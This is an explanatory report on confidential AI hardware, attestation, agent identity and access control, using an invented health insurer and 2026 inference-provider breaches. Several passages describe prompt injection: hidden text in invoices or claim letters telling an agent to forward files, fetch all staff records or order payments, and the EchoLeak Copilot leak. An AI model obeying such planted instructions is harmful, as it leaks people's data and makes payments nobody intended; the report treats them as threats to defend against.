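# Confidential AI and agent identity: attestation, keys and access control for enterprise model deployment

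## What is exposed when a model or agent runs on shared machines

Confidential AI means running language models and agents inside hardware that prevents the machine's operator from reading or altering the work, with protection that outsiders can verify for themselves. An agent is software in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and calls tools, such as a database query or a payment service. An agent identity is a verifiable identifier for one agent, distinct from its user's, that lets the systems it calls determine which agent is making a request. Companies now have to deal with both subjects at once because they rent the machines that run their models and let agents act inside their own systems.

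Companies can now buy confidential AI as a ready-made service. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere added hardware for confidential AI to its hosted service at no extra charge. In June 2026, Apple extended its private AI cloud to Google's machines, having previously run it only on its own chips and in its own data centres (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). Confidential computing, the general technique, can be used for any workload. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% had it in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

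### One request and the parties along its path

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) uses a financial-compliance application as its example. One agent takes in sensitive employee data and writes summaries, and another fetches supporting material from company systems, a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations. A single-agent version is enough to show where the data goes.

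A compliance officer types a question about one employee's transactions. The question goes to an agent running on a cloud machine. The agent adds its standing instructions and the employee's records, then sends everything to a model server, a machine with GPUs that holds the model's weights (the numbers produced by training). The model first outputs a request for a fraud score. The agent calls the fraud-scoring service and puts the result into the next prompt. The model then writes a summary for the officer.

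With no special protection, the parties along the path have roughly this much access:

| Party | At the agent | At the model server | At the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of that machine | Reads and can alter the question, the records, the agent's instructions and its passwords | Reads and can alter prompts, answers and weights | Reads and can alter the call and its result |
| Another tenant of that machine | No direct access, but may infer something from shared hardware | The same, and may find data left in GPU memory | No direct access, but may infer something from shared hardware |
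| Model provider | Sees only what the agent sends to the model | Reads prompts and answers if it runs the server; shapes every answer through the weights | No access, though its model chose the call |
| Tool owner | Supplies text that the agent will act on | No access, though its text enters the next prompt | Reads everything in the call and writes the result |

The operator has the most access because it controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Through the hypervisor, it can read and rewrite the memory of any ordinary virtual machine. An administrator with the right privileges or an intruder who takes over the operator's systems can do the same, so the danger exists even if the cloud company is honest.

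Other tenants are customers whose workloads share the hardware. They cannot read each other's memory, but one tenant can time its own use of a shared cache to infer something about what another did. GPUs have leaked data more directly. Forough and colleagues cite LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability in which data left in shared GPU memory let one tenant reconstruct another's conversation with a model.

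What is exposed between the model provider and others depends on who runs the server. If the provider runs it, the provider can see the prompts. If the provider ships its weights to someone else's machine, the operator of that machine can copy the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes confidentiality as something all sides want. The model owner wants to hide the weights, the data owner wants to hide inputs and outputs, and the service provider wants to be able to assure both that it can see neither. The company that built the agent also matters because it wrote the instructions that determine what the agent does with the records.

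The agent in the example would probably reach the fraud-scoring service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, describes it as a standard way to expose new tools to agent software. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits in July. An MCP server offers tools or data, and the AI application connects to it as a client. The MCP specification requires the application to get the user's explicit consent before it exposes user data to a server or invokes a tool. The protocol cannot enforce that rule, so whoever builds the application is responsible for following it. Many MCP servers also stand in front of another service and log in to it separately, which gives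 the data and the credentials one more place to leak.

### Why encryption on disk and on the network does not help here

Most of these machines already use encryption. Microsoft, for example, encrypts data in its Azure cloud at rest (on disk) and in transit (over the network). Neither protects data in use, which is data the processor is working on. Disk encryption no longer protects a file once the machine loads it into memory. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, protects a request only until it reaches the receiving program, which has to read the text.

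A model needs unencrypted access to the prompt. It turns the prompt into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, layer after layer, and the processor has to have the actual values to do the arithmetic. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out end-to-end encryption, the method that stops a messaging company from reading its users' messages, for Apple's cloud service because the data-centre hardware requires unencrypted access to the request.

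Some methods, of which homomorphic encryption is the best known, can compute on data while it stays encrypted. Forough and colleagues put their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, so an answer that normally takes two seconds would take from just over three minutes to more than five hours.

Under a zero data retention contract, a provider promises not to store prompts and outputs once it has answered. The text is still readable in memory while the model runs. Disputes in 2026 over what providers had kept also made some customers reluctant to rely on a promise alone.

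### Hardware that shuts the operator out

Confidential computing addresses the problem in the processor. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that maintains the standard definitions, describes it in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as protecting data in use by computing inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

A TEE is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the operator's own software cannot read or alter what runs in it. When an administrator copies a running server's memory to a file, the officer's question appears there in plain text if the compliance agent was running as an ordinary program. If the agent was running in a typical TEE, that part of the file is scrambled, because the processor encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it only for computation. The Consortium counts the host operating system, the hypervisor,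 system administrators and the owner of the infrastructure among the parties a TEE may have to keep out. It says it aims to make such an attack not worth the cost, and it does not promise absolute security.

Early TEEs had little memory and ran only programs written specifically for them. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine run as a TEE. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, describes it as designed to work like any other virtual machine while keeping its contents from the operator. The company can pack the compliance agent and its operating system into much the same disk image it would use anywhere, and ask the cloud for a confidential VM under Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, the processor features that provide one. The operator still starts the machine, decides when it runs and can switch it off, but can't look inside.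 This protection covers only the CPU's memory, so a model server's GPUs need their own confidential mode.

Isolation is of little use to customers who cannot tell whether it is on or what is running inside it. Checking this remotely takes a few standard cryptographic tools. One is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

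Public-key cryptography uses keys in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key openly. Only the holder of the private key can sign a message with it, and anyone with the public key can check who signed the message and whether it has changed since. Anyone can also encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. A certificate is a statement that a given public key belongs to a given party, signed by someone the checker already trusts. Certificates can form a chain that starts from a root key the checker has accepted in advance, with the key in each certificate used to verify the signature on the next.

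A measurement is a hash of the software loaded into a TEE. Suppose someone adds a line to the compliance agent's startup code that sends each question to an outside address. If the measurement covers that code, the altered version's measurement will differ from the approved one, however well the line is hidden.

Attestation is how a TEE proves to a remote party what hardware it runs on and what software it is running. The TEE produces evidence, which is a report containing the measurement. The hardware signs this report with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value, the measurement it expects for software it has approved. The relying party then acts on the result. In the example, the company's gateway would withhold the employee's records until the verifier had accepted the cloud machine's evidence.

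### What an agent changes about access

Access control has to cover more than who can look at the agent. When a program requests a file from the employee-records system, that system must determine whether to release it.

In identification, the program claims to be the compliance agent. Authentication tests that claim, for instance by having the program sign a message with a private key that only the compliance agent should hold. Authorisation determines what the agent may do, here whether it may read this employee's file now. To avoid repeating these steps at every call, a login service usually issues an access token, a time-limited credential that specifies what its holder may do. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a thief can use a copy until it expires.

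When an agent acts for a user, both must be authenticated. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, separates the check on the agent's software from the check on the user, and also calls for a record of the user's intent to delegate particular permissions. Agents today often act in ways that services cannot distinguish from the user's own actions, so the records system cannot determine whether the officer or the agent opened a file. Guidance on agents from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies lists such accountability gaps among the risks.

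Sources disagree about how new these problems are. South treats an agent that calls an outside service as an ordinary client application, subject to the established rules for logging in. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly regards many of the difficulties as decades-old problems in identity management. Forough and colleagues argue that agents are a distinct problem. In ordinary software, they point out, programmers fix the logic in advance and keep it separate from the data. An agent's next action, however, depends on text it reads, and the model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those planted in a document.

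Prompt injection means planting text that an agent will read and may follow as an instruction. A supplier's invoice might contain, in white letters on a white page, a sentence telling the agent to forward an employee's file to an outside address. In the EchoLeak case of 2025, which Forough and colleagues describe, a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. Established rules for identity and access can determine which agent is making a request, but they were never meant to determine whether its user wanted the request made.

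Agents also fit poorly with the access rules that companies apply to employees. An employee gets an account on joining, may keep it for years, and uses it at a human pace. Agents start on demand, may exist for a single task, and can create further agents to do part of the work. Bodea and colleagues simulated a cloud load of 10,000 agents handling a million prompts in twelve hours, or about 23 a second. Nobody can approve actions one by one at that rate, and South expects users who face thousands of requests to start approving them by reflex. MCP's authorisation still assumes that a person approves access in a browser, as Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) acknowledge in *The New MCP Roadmap*, but callers are increasingly agents acting for a user who is not there.

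### Two proofs

A company that wants to use agents on rented machines needs two proofs. Before the machine receives data or keys, it must prove to the data owner what software it runs. The agent must prove to the resource owner (whoever controls the database or tool) which agent it is and on whose authority it acts before it gets access.

Suppose the compliance agent relies on attestation alone. It runs in a confidential VM, the company has checked the evidence, and the operator can see only encrypted memory. But the agent logs in to the employee-records system with a password that a dozen other agents also use. An injected sentence in a document tells it to fetch the files of the entire staff. The TEE does not stop this, because the software is exactly what the company approved, and the records system accepts the valid password and returns the files. The log cannot show which agent made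 the request.

Now suppose the deployment can prove only the agent's identity. The agent has a token that gives it access to one employee's file for ten minutes, so the records system refuses its requests for anyone else's. But the agent runs in an ordinary virtual machine, where an intruder with the operator's access can read the file as soon as it arrives in memory and copy the agent's private key. With that key, the intruder can log in as the agent from anywhere and request whatever the agent could have requested, and the records system will treat those requests as valid.

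An agent proves its identity with a key, so anyone who obtains the key can impersonate it. On a rented machine, keeping the key secret depends on the hardware. A company can tie the agent's identity to the hardware by issuing its credentials only to a machine that has passed attestation. Even then, if the agent is allowed to read an employee's file and send email, an injected instruction to email that file to a stranger passes both the attestation and identity checks.

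## Deciding which workloads need this protection

Protected hardware and separate agent identities take money and staff time, and many workloads can do without them. A company that uses a model to draft job advertisements loses little if somebody reads the prompts. To find the workloads that do need protection, a company can take them one at a time:

1. List what the workload holds that someone could steal, alter or misuse. For a model or agent, this means at least the prompts, retrieved documents, model weights, credentials and logs.
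2. For each of these assets, name the party most likely to go after it, and estimate what the loss would cost.
3. Rule out every form of protection that still leaves that party with access, and take the cheapest of the rest.
4. Check the choice against the law and the company's own contracts, which may demand more.

A company can choose from five main forms of protection: a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, a single-tenant service, a TEE, its own hardware, and cryptographic methods that compute on data without decrypting it.

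### An invented example: the insurer's claims agent

The insurer in this example is fictional. It sells health insurance in the EU and handles several thousand medical claims a day. It runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on GPUs rented from a cloud provider. It has also trained a small set of extra weights on its past claims, which the model server loads on top of the public ones.

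The insurer's agent runs on another rented machine. An employee who handles claims assigns it a batch of them. For each claim, the agent reads the medical documents the customer sent in, looks up the policy and earlier claims in a claims database, and asks the model what the policy covers. It can then order a payment of up to €1,000. The claims handler decides on larger payments and all refusals.

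### Assets and adversaries

The agent pastes medical documents into its prompts, so the prompts contain names and diagnoses. The main adversary is the operator of the rented machines, or an intruder with the operator's access. A customer is another possible adversary, who could use prompt injection in the documents to cause a wrong payment without reading any secret data.

The public weights don't need to be secret, but they need protection from tampering, because someone who altered them could change which claims the agent pays. The extra weights should stay secret, since a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. In October 2026, intruders at Fireworks AI, an inference provider (a company that runs models for others), obtained some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights, according to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026).

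Credentials and logs are easy to overlook. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records of its coding agents' work. Those records contained unredacted credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace cache. At Uber, which also used Fireworks, an attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts never fired. Encrypted memory would probably not have stopped that attack, because the credentials were genuine.

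Users also put credentials into prompts themselves. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the Fireworks breach exposed third-party API keys (the passwords that programs use) belonging to users of the workspace software Notion. A company that sends prompts to an outside provider should therefore assume that some contain working keys.

Sometimes the threat is another customer, or a software fault that exposes data without any attacker. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) describes a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the software serving the model. The bug exposed pages of the KV cache across requests, without a dishonest operator or a break-in. A KV cache holds the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it carries information about other people's prompts.

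### How retention promises failed in 2026

A zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract requires the least work for a company that already sends its prompts to an outside provider. Several disclosures in November 2026 showed how far customers could rely on these contracts.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a direct test by the industrial security company Dragos, where Moore is chief research officer. The team planted canary tokens, bait that raises an alarm when someone uses it, in about two million prompts. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), the team sent the prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service. Any use of one of these keys was therefore a sign that somebody had seen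 the prompt containing it.

Three hosting companies turned out to have intruders who were copying data, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred keys, and tested some of the keys within hours. The anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the requests stolen from the other two companies included some that Dragos had marked ZDR. The true number of breached companies could be higher, because an attacker who read the prompts without using the bait would not have triggered an alert.

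Some of the leaks needed no break-in. Dragos found that in a marketplace where requests go to the cheapest reseller, a seller could switch on logging and keep customers' prompts. One Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection".

The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Dragos had identified the Chinese company MiniMax as exposing data from users who had opted out of retention. In its own account, published on 24 November, MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including some marked zero data retention (ZDR), stored the links in security logs and opened some of them. MiniMax said that apart from the opened links, it had found no sign of prompts or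 answers reaching third parties, but The News International reports that unidentified parties accessed the data. Even by MiniMax's account, it logged parts of prompts that the ZDR setting should have kept out of its logs.

OpenRouter routes customers' requests to many inference providers through a single interface. In response to the Dragos findings, it removed three providers and withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the researchers had flagged some of the providers concerned, and the company removed further endpoints as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of broken promises. OpenRouter now requires validation before it restores any of the endpoints, and it is adapting the canary method to test providers continuously. The findings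 showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

Fireworks AI promised Notion by contract that it would retain no data, but Notion discovered while investigating an intrusion that Fireworks had retained some, according to Notion's help page as quoted by KIberblick. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on 4 November. Two days later it learned that customer data might be involved. The final dataset contained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts had no label showing who had written them.

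Fireworks's account is hard to reconcile with this. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports the company's statement that its inference service has ZDR on by default and that it had seen no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs. The two accounts may refer to different systems. Notion used Fireworks for ordinary inference and for classification jobs that showed customers how they were using AI, and the leaked transcripts came from the classification jobs. Fireworks lists parts of datasets among the stolen material. If it stored the transcripts as a dataset, it may not have counted them as inference traffic. This explanation is a guess, but a customer can avoid the ambiguity by asking whether the ZDR promise covers batch jobs, evaluations and training data as well as live requests.

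ZDR is still useful despite these failures. If a provider stores nothing, an intruder gets only the requests that arrive during the break-in, not years of old ones. But the provider can still lose those prompts even if it fully keeps its promise.

### What speaks for and against each option

**A ZDR contract** needs no engineering and gives the customer a legal claim if the provider breaks it. It also works for closed models, which customers aren't allowed to run on machines they choose. However, *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that customers have no evidence that the provider's software enforces the policy.

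A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement can also cover less than its name suggests. OpenRouter defines zero retention as no routine storage after processing. It has a separate tier called Safety Retention, and says some providers that don't train on data still keep it, for example for abuse scanning or legal reasons. OpenRouter also warns that its ZDR setting covers only the choice of inference provider, so web search or other tools the customer enables may have different terms. Anthropic has a help page on which products its ZDR agreements cover. A buyer should get written confirmation of the terms for the exact model it plans to use, including whether any safety retention overrides the agreement. It can also plant its own canary tokens, as Dragos advises, and treat any use of one as an incident.

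**A single-tenant service** runs the model on machines reserved for one customer. It doesn't limit the operator's own access, so it suits a company that trusts the operator but worries about sharing machines with other customers. A leak like Cloudflare's could not expose one company's data to another, but it could still put one patient's details into an answer about a different patient of the same insurer.

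A TEE keeps the operator out and lets the customer check this before sending anything. It is the only option that runs at practical speed on rented machines without depending on the operator's good behaviour. *Securing the Agentic Future*, a Confidential Computing Consortium paper addressed to governments, argues for technical guarantees in place of contractual assurances. The Consortium has an interest in this conclusion, since it exists to promote the technology and its members include companies that sell it, but the events of November support its point about contracts.

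A TEE protects the software the customer has approved, but it doesn't correct bugs in that software. The SGLang bug could have mixed up requests inside a TEE just as it did outside one, and in the Phala incident of November 2026 an attacker could read requests even though the hardware worked as designed. The hardware also has weaknesses, and the protection slows the model somewhat. The customer also needs people who can check the attestation evidence and keep the list of approved software up to date.

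**The company's own hardware** removes the outside operator, but the company's own administrators can read the same memory. The company also needs machines, space and staff, and it can run only models whose weights it can obtain. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* gives a price of US$6,950 for the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list, NVIDIA's DGX Spark. That is a desktop computer, and an insurer with thousands of claims a day would need far more computing capacity. Dragos thinks that for most teams, self-hosting makes sense only for the most sensitive work.

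**Cryptographic computation** keeps data hidden even from the machine that processes it, without relying on special hardware. With homomorphic encryption, the server returns an encrypted result that only the customer can decrypt. In the Paillier scheme, for example, multiplying the encrypted forms of 3 and 4 produces an encrypted form of 7. This is enough to compute sums, but a language model also has to multiply hidden values by each other and apply functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Fully homomorphic schemes can add and multiply, and they usually approximate other functions with polynomials. Each operation in these schemes adds noise to the encrypted number, so a long computation needs a slow refreshing step before the noise makes the value unrecoverable.

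Secure multi-party computation splits each number into random-looking shares and gives each share to a different organisation's server. Suppose a patient is 47 and all arithmetic wraps round at 100. One server gets 80 and the other gets 67. The shares add up to 147, which wraps to 47, but neither share alone reveals anything about the age. To double the age, each server doubles its own share, which gives 60 and 34 after wrapping, and these add up to 94. Multiplying or comparing two hidden numbers requires the servers to exchange messages, and a language model performs these operations in every layer. If the organisations pool their shares, they can recover the original numbers.

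If the insurer's agent uses 30 seconds of model time per claim, the overhead that Forough and colleagues estimate would increase this to between 50 minutes and three and a half days. For now, these methods suit small calculations, such as a fraud score from a simple model, better than a claims agent built on a large model.

The options can be combined. A company that rents a TEE will still want a ZDR clause in the contract, and one with its own GPUs can run TEEs on them to keep its administrators out.

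### What the law requires

In the EU, three laws bear on the insurer's choice. None of them names TEEs or agent identity.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost, and gives encryption and pseudonymisation as examples. Article 28 allows the insurer to use only processors (companies that handle personal data on its behalf) that offer sufficient guarantees, and it requires a contract with each. The insurer therefore still needs a contract with the cloud provider even if it uses a TEE. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before large-scale processing of health data, and the list of assets and adversaries is a good start on one.

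The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to most EU insurers since January 2025, comes closest to requiring confidential computing. Article 9 requires financial firms to maintain high standards of confidentiality and integrity for data at rest, in transit and in use. The European Commission's 2024 technical standards on risk management under DORA also require firms to have rules for encrypting data in use where necessary. A firm that cannot encrypt such data must process it in a separated and protected environment or take equivalent measures. A TEE seems to fit that description well, but an insurer could argue that its own locked-down servers count as "equivalent measures".

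The same standards require firms to uniquely identify and authenticate the people and systems that access their information. An agent is a system, so an insurer whose agent shares a login with other programs would have trouble showing that it complies.

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents and puts most of its security duties on high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attacks, including attacks on confidentiality. The list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not settling claims, so the insurer's agent probably falls outside these duties unless it also helps set premiums. The Act also requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to give the models and their infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

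Some governments limit how their staff use AI according to where the model runs. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* cites guidelines from Taiwan's Executive Yuan that bar its staff from giving generative AI confidential or personal information. Staff may use closed models on the government's premises once someone has confirmed the environment is secure, depending on the classification of the material.

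### What agencies and industry advise

The guidance on agents from CISA and its partner agencies and the UK government's 2025 code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI are both voluntary. The UK has also asked industry for information on secure AI infrastructure, in one of the two consultations that the Confidential Computing Consortium answered.

In the US, the most specific work on agent identity is a NIST project still at the planning stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February, proposes using commercially available products to show how existing identity standards can apply to agents, and publishing the results as a practice guide. The candidate standards include MCP, OAuth (which MCP relies on for access tokens) and SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic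 identities.

The project covers agents inside enterprises, where a company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, systems that use only a language model and its training data, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. The insurer's agent would be in scope because it chooses its own database queries and orders payments, but a chatbot that only looked up policy terms and answered questions would not.

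Booth and colleagues ask whether companies should tie an agent's identity to specific hardware and how they would enforce this, but they leave the question to commenters and do not mention TEEs. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for a conference session on 10 November, Galluzzo (2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The notice still describes the demonstration project as planned, so companies have no finished NIST guide to work from.

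In its response to a separate NIST consultation on securing agents, the Confidential Computing Consortium asked the US to define assurance levels for "Confidential AI", so that a provider could credibly show that it is technically unable to access user data. It asked the UK to push for a common format for attestation reports from AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA. Assurance levels would help buyers, who have to work out for themselves what each vendor means by "confidential". But the levels are still a proposal from an interested party, and a company cannot yet require one in a tender.

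### Placing the insurer's assets

The insurer can now go through its list.

| Asset | Main adversary | Harm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and medical documents | The cloud operator, or an intruder with its access | Customers' diagnoses leak | TEEs for both the agent and the model server |
| Public model weights | Anyone who could alter them | The agent pays the wrong claims | No secrecy; check the files' hashes when the TEE loads them |
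| Extra weights trained on claims | The cloud operator, or an intruder with its access | Past claims leak, and a competitor gains a trained model | TEE, with the weights encrypted until the machine has proved what it runs |
| Credentials for the database and payments | An intruder in the machine's memory, or anyone who reads a careless log | Someone else queries claims or orders payments as the agent | TEE, and credentials that expire quickly |
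| Logs | An outside provider that stores them, or the insurer's own staff | The same as for the documents, over a longer period | The insurer's own hardware, with credentials and most medical details removed |
| Authority to order payments | A customer who plants instructions in a document | Payments that nobody intended | None of the five; a limit and a check outside the model |

For the medical documents, the insurer rejects a single-tenant service because the operator could still read them, and cryptographic computation because it is too slow. Running the model on its own hardware would be a reasonable alternative to TEEs, and might well be better if the insurer already had enough GPUs and people to run them. The insurer keeps its logs on its own hardware in any case, because storing and searching text takes no GPUs and the Cursor case shows what someone can access with an old log.

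The workload in the last row needs a different kind of protection, because an instruction hidden in a customer's letter works just as well inside a TEE. The €1,000 limit caps the loss on each payment but not the total, since the same customer can send more letters.

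## Setting up confidential CPUs and GPUs, and what they cost

A confidential VM is enough for the insurer's agent, but the model server also needs a GPU in confidential mode. NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a confidential VM under Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP.

NVIDIA publishes few details of how its confidential GPUs work with confidential CPUs. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the design by adding logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and watching what passed between an H100 GPU and a confidential VM. NVIDIA's first generation of GPUs with a confidential mode was Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, and the second was Blackwell, which includes the B200, B300 and RTX Pro 6000. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the newer Rubin as the third, but the 2026 benchmarks compared below cover only Hopper and Blackwell.

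### Joining a confidential VM to a GPU

Disks and network cards usually read and write a computer's memory without going through the processor. A confidential VM blocks this for its private memory, because the operator controls the devices. Software in the VM can still use a disk safely by encrypting each file before sending it to the disk. But a GPU has to compute on unencrypted data, so it needs its own protected area and a safe way to exchange data with the VM.

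The setup goes roughly like this:

1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode, resets it so that the change takes effect, and assigns it to the VM.
2. The GPU checks the signatures on its own firmware and puts a firewall around most of its memory.
3. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the VM, agrees on a shared secret with a control processor on the GPU. Both sides derive their encryption keys from this secret. An H100 uses 44 of them, for different engines, directions and privilege levels.
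4. Software in the VM checks the GPU's attestation evidence and then marks the GPU as ready for work.

When the model server sends a prompt to the GPU, the driver encrypts it and puts it in a staging buffer (also called a bounce buffer), an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the data over PCIe, the connection between the processor and its add-in cards, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its own memory. Answers take the same route back. Each channel keeps a counter that changes with every message, so the check fails if the operator resends an old message.

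The CPU's commands to the GPU also travel through an encrypted channel. On the control channel that Gu and colleagues could inspect, the encryption covered the content of each command but not the queue information around it. An attacker on the host could therefore see when calls happen, and might repeat, reorder or drop some of them by changing the queue's position markers. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA. They couldn't inspect the closed-source part of CUDA (NVIDIA's GPU programming system), which handles most of the model's own data and commands.

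The GPU does not encrypt data in its memory as the CPU does, but a firewall blocks access from the host. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by scanning the GPU's control registers from the host. Turning on confidential mode cut the share of registers that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%. Someone who opened the chip package and probed the memory inside could in principle read the data, but NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

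With this design, computation on the GPU runs at almost full speed. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that large matrix multiplications on a B300 ran at 99.8% of their normal speed in confidential mode. Nearly all the slowdown comes from moving data and commands into and out of the GPU.

A large model may need several GPUs, which exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast interconnect. Hopper GPUs leave this traffic unencrypted, while Blackwell GPUs encrypt it in hardware.

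A planned design called trusted I/O would remove the staging buffer by letting an attested GPU read the VM's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell still relied on staging buffers with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. Linux gained the first part of the necessary support for trusted I/O in February 2026.

### One GPU, a whole machine or a partition

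Customers can rent protected GPUs in three shapes:

| Shape | What the tenant gets | Traffic between GPUs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | One GPU attached to one confidential VM | None | The model has to fit in one GPU's memory |
| Whole Hopper machine | Eight GPUs and the four switches between them, all attached to one VM | Unencrypted, on links that no other tenant shares | The tenant takes all eight GPUs even if it needs two |
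| Partition of a Blackwell machine | One, two, four or eight GPUs, while other tenants use the rest | Encrypted | The tenant cannot verify the software that controls the switches |

NVIDIA calls the whole-machine shape Protected PCIe, because only the PCIe traffic gets encrypted.

Tenants on a partitioned machine share the fabric, the switches and links that connect the GPUs. The operator runs a program called Fabric Manager on the host to divide the fabric before a tenant's VM starts. On their eight-GPU B300 machine, Yin and Wang found 15 permitted partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with one. Activating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds. Two tenants with two GPUs each ran side by side, and each could see only its own GPUs. Within a partition, two GPUs exchanged data at 510 GB/s, about 45 times the speed of a single encrypted connection from the VM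 to a GPU.

A tenant of such a partition can verify its VM's evidence, each GPU's report and confidential mode, and the state of the links as seen from inside the VM. It cannot verify which Fabric Manager program the operator runs, how the operator has configured it, or the routing tables in the switches, which determine where the tenant's traffic can go. Blackwell's encryption should keep misrouted traffic unreadable, but Yin and Wang did not test such an attack. They suggest signing the routing tables and running Fabric Manager in a VM that tenants can attest. For now, a tenant can avoid the problem by choosing a model that fits on a single GPU.

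### What goes inside the boundary around an agent

Forough and colleagues sketch a single-agent system in which one attested boundary contains the model, the agent's local memory, its credentials, the component that fetches documents, and the checks on tool calls.

The model has to run inside the confidential VM to keep its prompts secret and its weights unaltered. The agent's memory, whether conversation history or a KV cache, contains the same documents as the prompts, so the VM should encrypt any of it before the agent saves it to disk. The operator can read an ordinary disk image, so the VM should receive credentials only after it has started and passed attestation.

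The check that enforces tool policy, the rules on which calls the agent may make, should also run inside the protected environment, because the operator could switch it off on an unprotected machine. It should still be a separate program from the model, so that an instruction hidden in a document can change the calls the model attempts but not the rules.

External tools, storage services and search indexes run outside the agent's TEE. The TEE can't control what these services do with the data they receive, so the agent should send each service only the data that service needs.

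The insurer has two boundaries because its agent and its model server run on different machines. Prompts travel between them over a network that the cloud operator controls, so the encrypted connection has to end inside each VM. If it ended at a load balancer in front of the model server, the operator could read the prompts there.

Management software can also weaken the boundary around a confidential VM. Many companies use Kubernetes to start and supervise programs across a group of machines. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command, kubectl exec, to open a session inside a confidential VM and read its data. If the cloud provider administers the cluster, it regains the access that the hardware took away. Their system disables memory dumps in the VM and gives keys only to an application that has passed its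 own attestation. Attesting the application added about 0.015 seconds to the roughly 1.16 seconds needed for the VM and GPU, and did not measurably slow the model.

### What the 2026 benchmarks found

Vendors of confidential inference wrote the two detailed Blackwell studies. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested B200s for Confidential.ai in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, and Yin and Wang tested B300s for Phala. A third vendor, Tinfoil, published measurements by Verma and Drean (2026) in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* NVIDIA reported results on its own hardware in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work at Mozilla's Anonym and used a Google Cloud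 machine.

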